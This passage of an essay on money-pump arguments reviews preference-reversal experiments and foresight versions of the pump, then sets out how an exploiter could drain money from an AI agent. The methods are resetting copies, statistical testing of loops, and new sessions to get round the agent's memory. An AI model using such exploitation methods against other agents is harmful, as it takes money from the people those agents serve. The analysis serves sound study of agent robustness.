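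In later experiments, the lesson carried over to choices outside the pump. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) money-pumped people on gambles and found fewer preference reversals in hypothetical questions about outcomes such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mainly changed by putting lower prices on the riskier option. In a 2007 experiment by Cherry and Shogren, examples of money pumps had similar effects without anyone losing real money. An agent may therefore learn to resist a pump from descriptions alone, and language models' training data probably includes many such descriptions.

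Reversals last longer when nobody exploits them openly. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden had people trade gambles in repeated markets without arbitrage. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but the reversals did not go away. Experienced traders may therefore be better targets for a reversal pump, because the price gap removes much of the profit. The exploiter would have to make the losses hard to notice, for example by spacing trades far apart or mixing in other offers.

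### Agents that remember, foresee or refuse

An agent that knows the whole sequence of offers can avoid the simplest pump. Suppose it holds A, and the exploiter plans to offer C for A and a premium, then B for C, then A for B, stopping at the first refusal. The agent can work out that if it accepts the second offer, it will also accept the third and end up with A and less money. It prefers to keep C, so it accepts only the first offer.

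In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz answers this with a persistent exploiter, who repeats an offer if the agent refuses it. The exploiter makes exactly three offers to an agent that reasons backwards. Each offer depends on what the agent holds: C for A and a small premium, B for C, or A for B.

1. At the last offer, it accepts the swap whatever it holds, because it prefers what it would get.
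2. At the second offer, if it holds C, accepting leads to A and refusing leads to B, so it accepts. If it still holds A, accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C, with the premium paid either way, so it accepts again.
3. At the first offer, it holds A. Accepting leads back to A and refusing leads to B, with the premium paid in both cases. It prefers A to B, so it accepts.

The agent ends up with A and less money, even though it foresaw every step. According to Gustafsson, foresight blocks only the standard version of the money-pump argument.

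An agent can still escape by remembering where it started and refusing any trade that would complete a losing loop. Gustafsson argues that sticking to a plan in this way runs into problems as an account of rational choice, but even if that is right, an exploiter gains nothing when the agent refuses to trade. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden suggest that people avoid confidence tricks mainly through habits such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than by having consistent preferences. An AI agent could likewise be protected by a simple rule against paying for anything it has recently given up.

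The 240 separate offers would not reveal such a rule if the exploiter reset the agent before each one. With a resettable copy, the exploiter can instead run the whole loop and reset the agent only at the end, so that its memory carries over between legs. If the agent completes 59 loops without a refusal, the exploiter can be 95% confident that it would complete at least 95% of such loops. This test takes 177 offers and also shows that each leg is reliable (own calculation).

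It shows only that the first round works. If the agent remembers earlier rounds, the exploiter has to keep running the copy until it stops paying. An agent that pays $19 a round and refuses from the third round on yields $38 in total, however many more offers the exploiter makes. The exploiter may be able to restore the profit by moving to another copy, or by starting a new session if the agent's memory doesn't carry over. Against a person, or an agent with a permanent record of its trades, the exploiter would need a new cycle, and the experiments on people suggest that the person or agent might recognise that one too.
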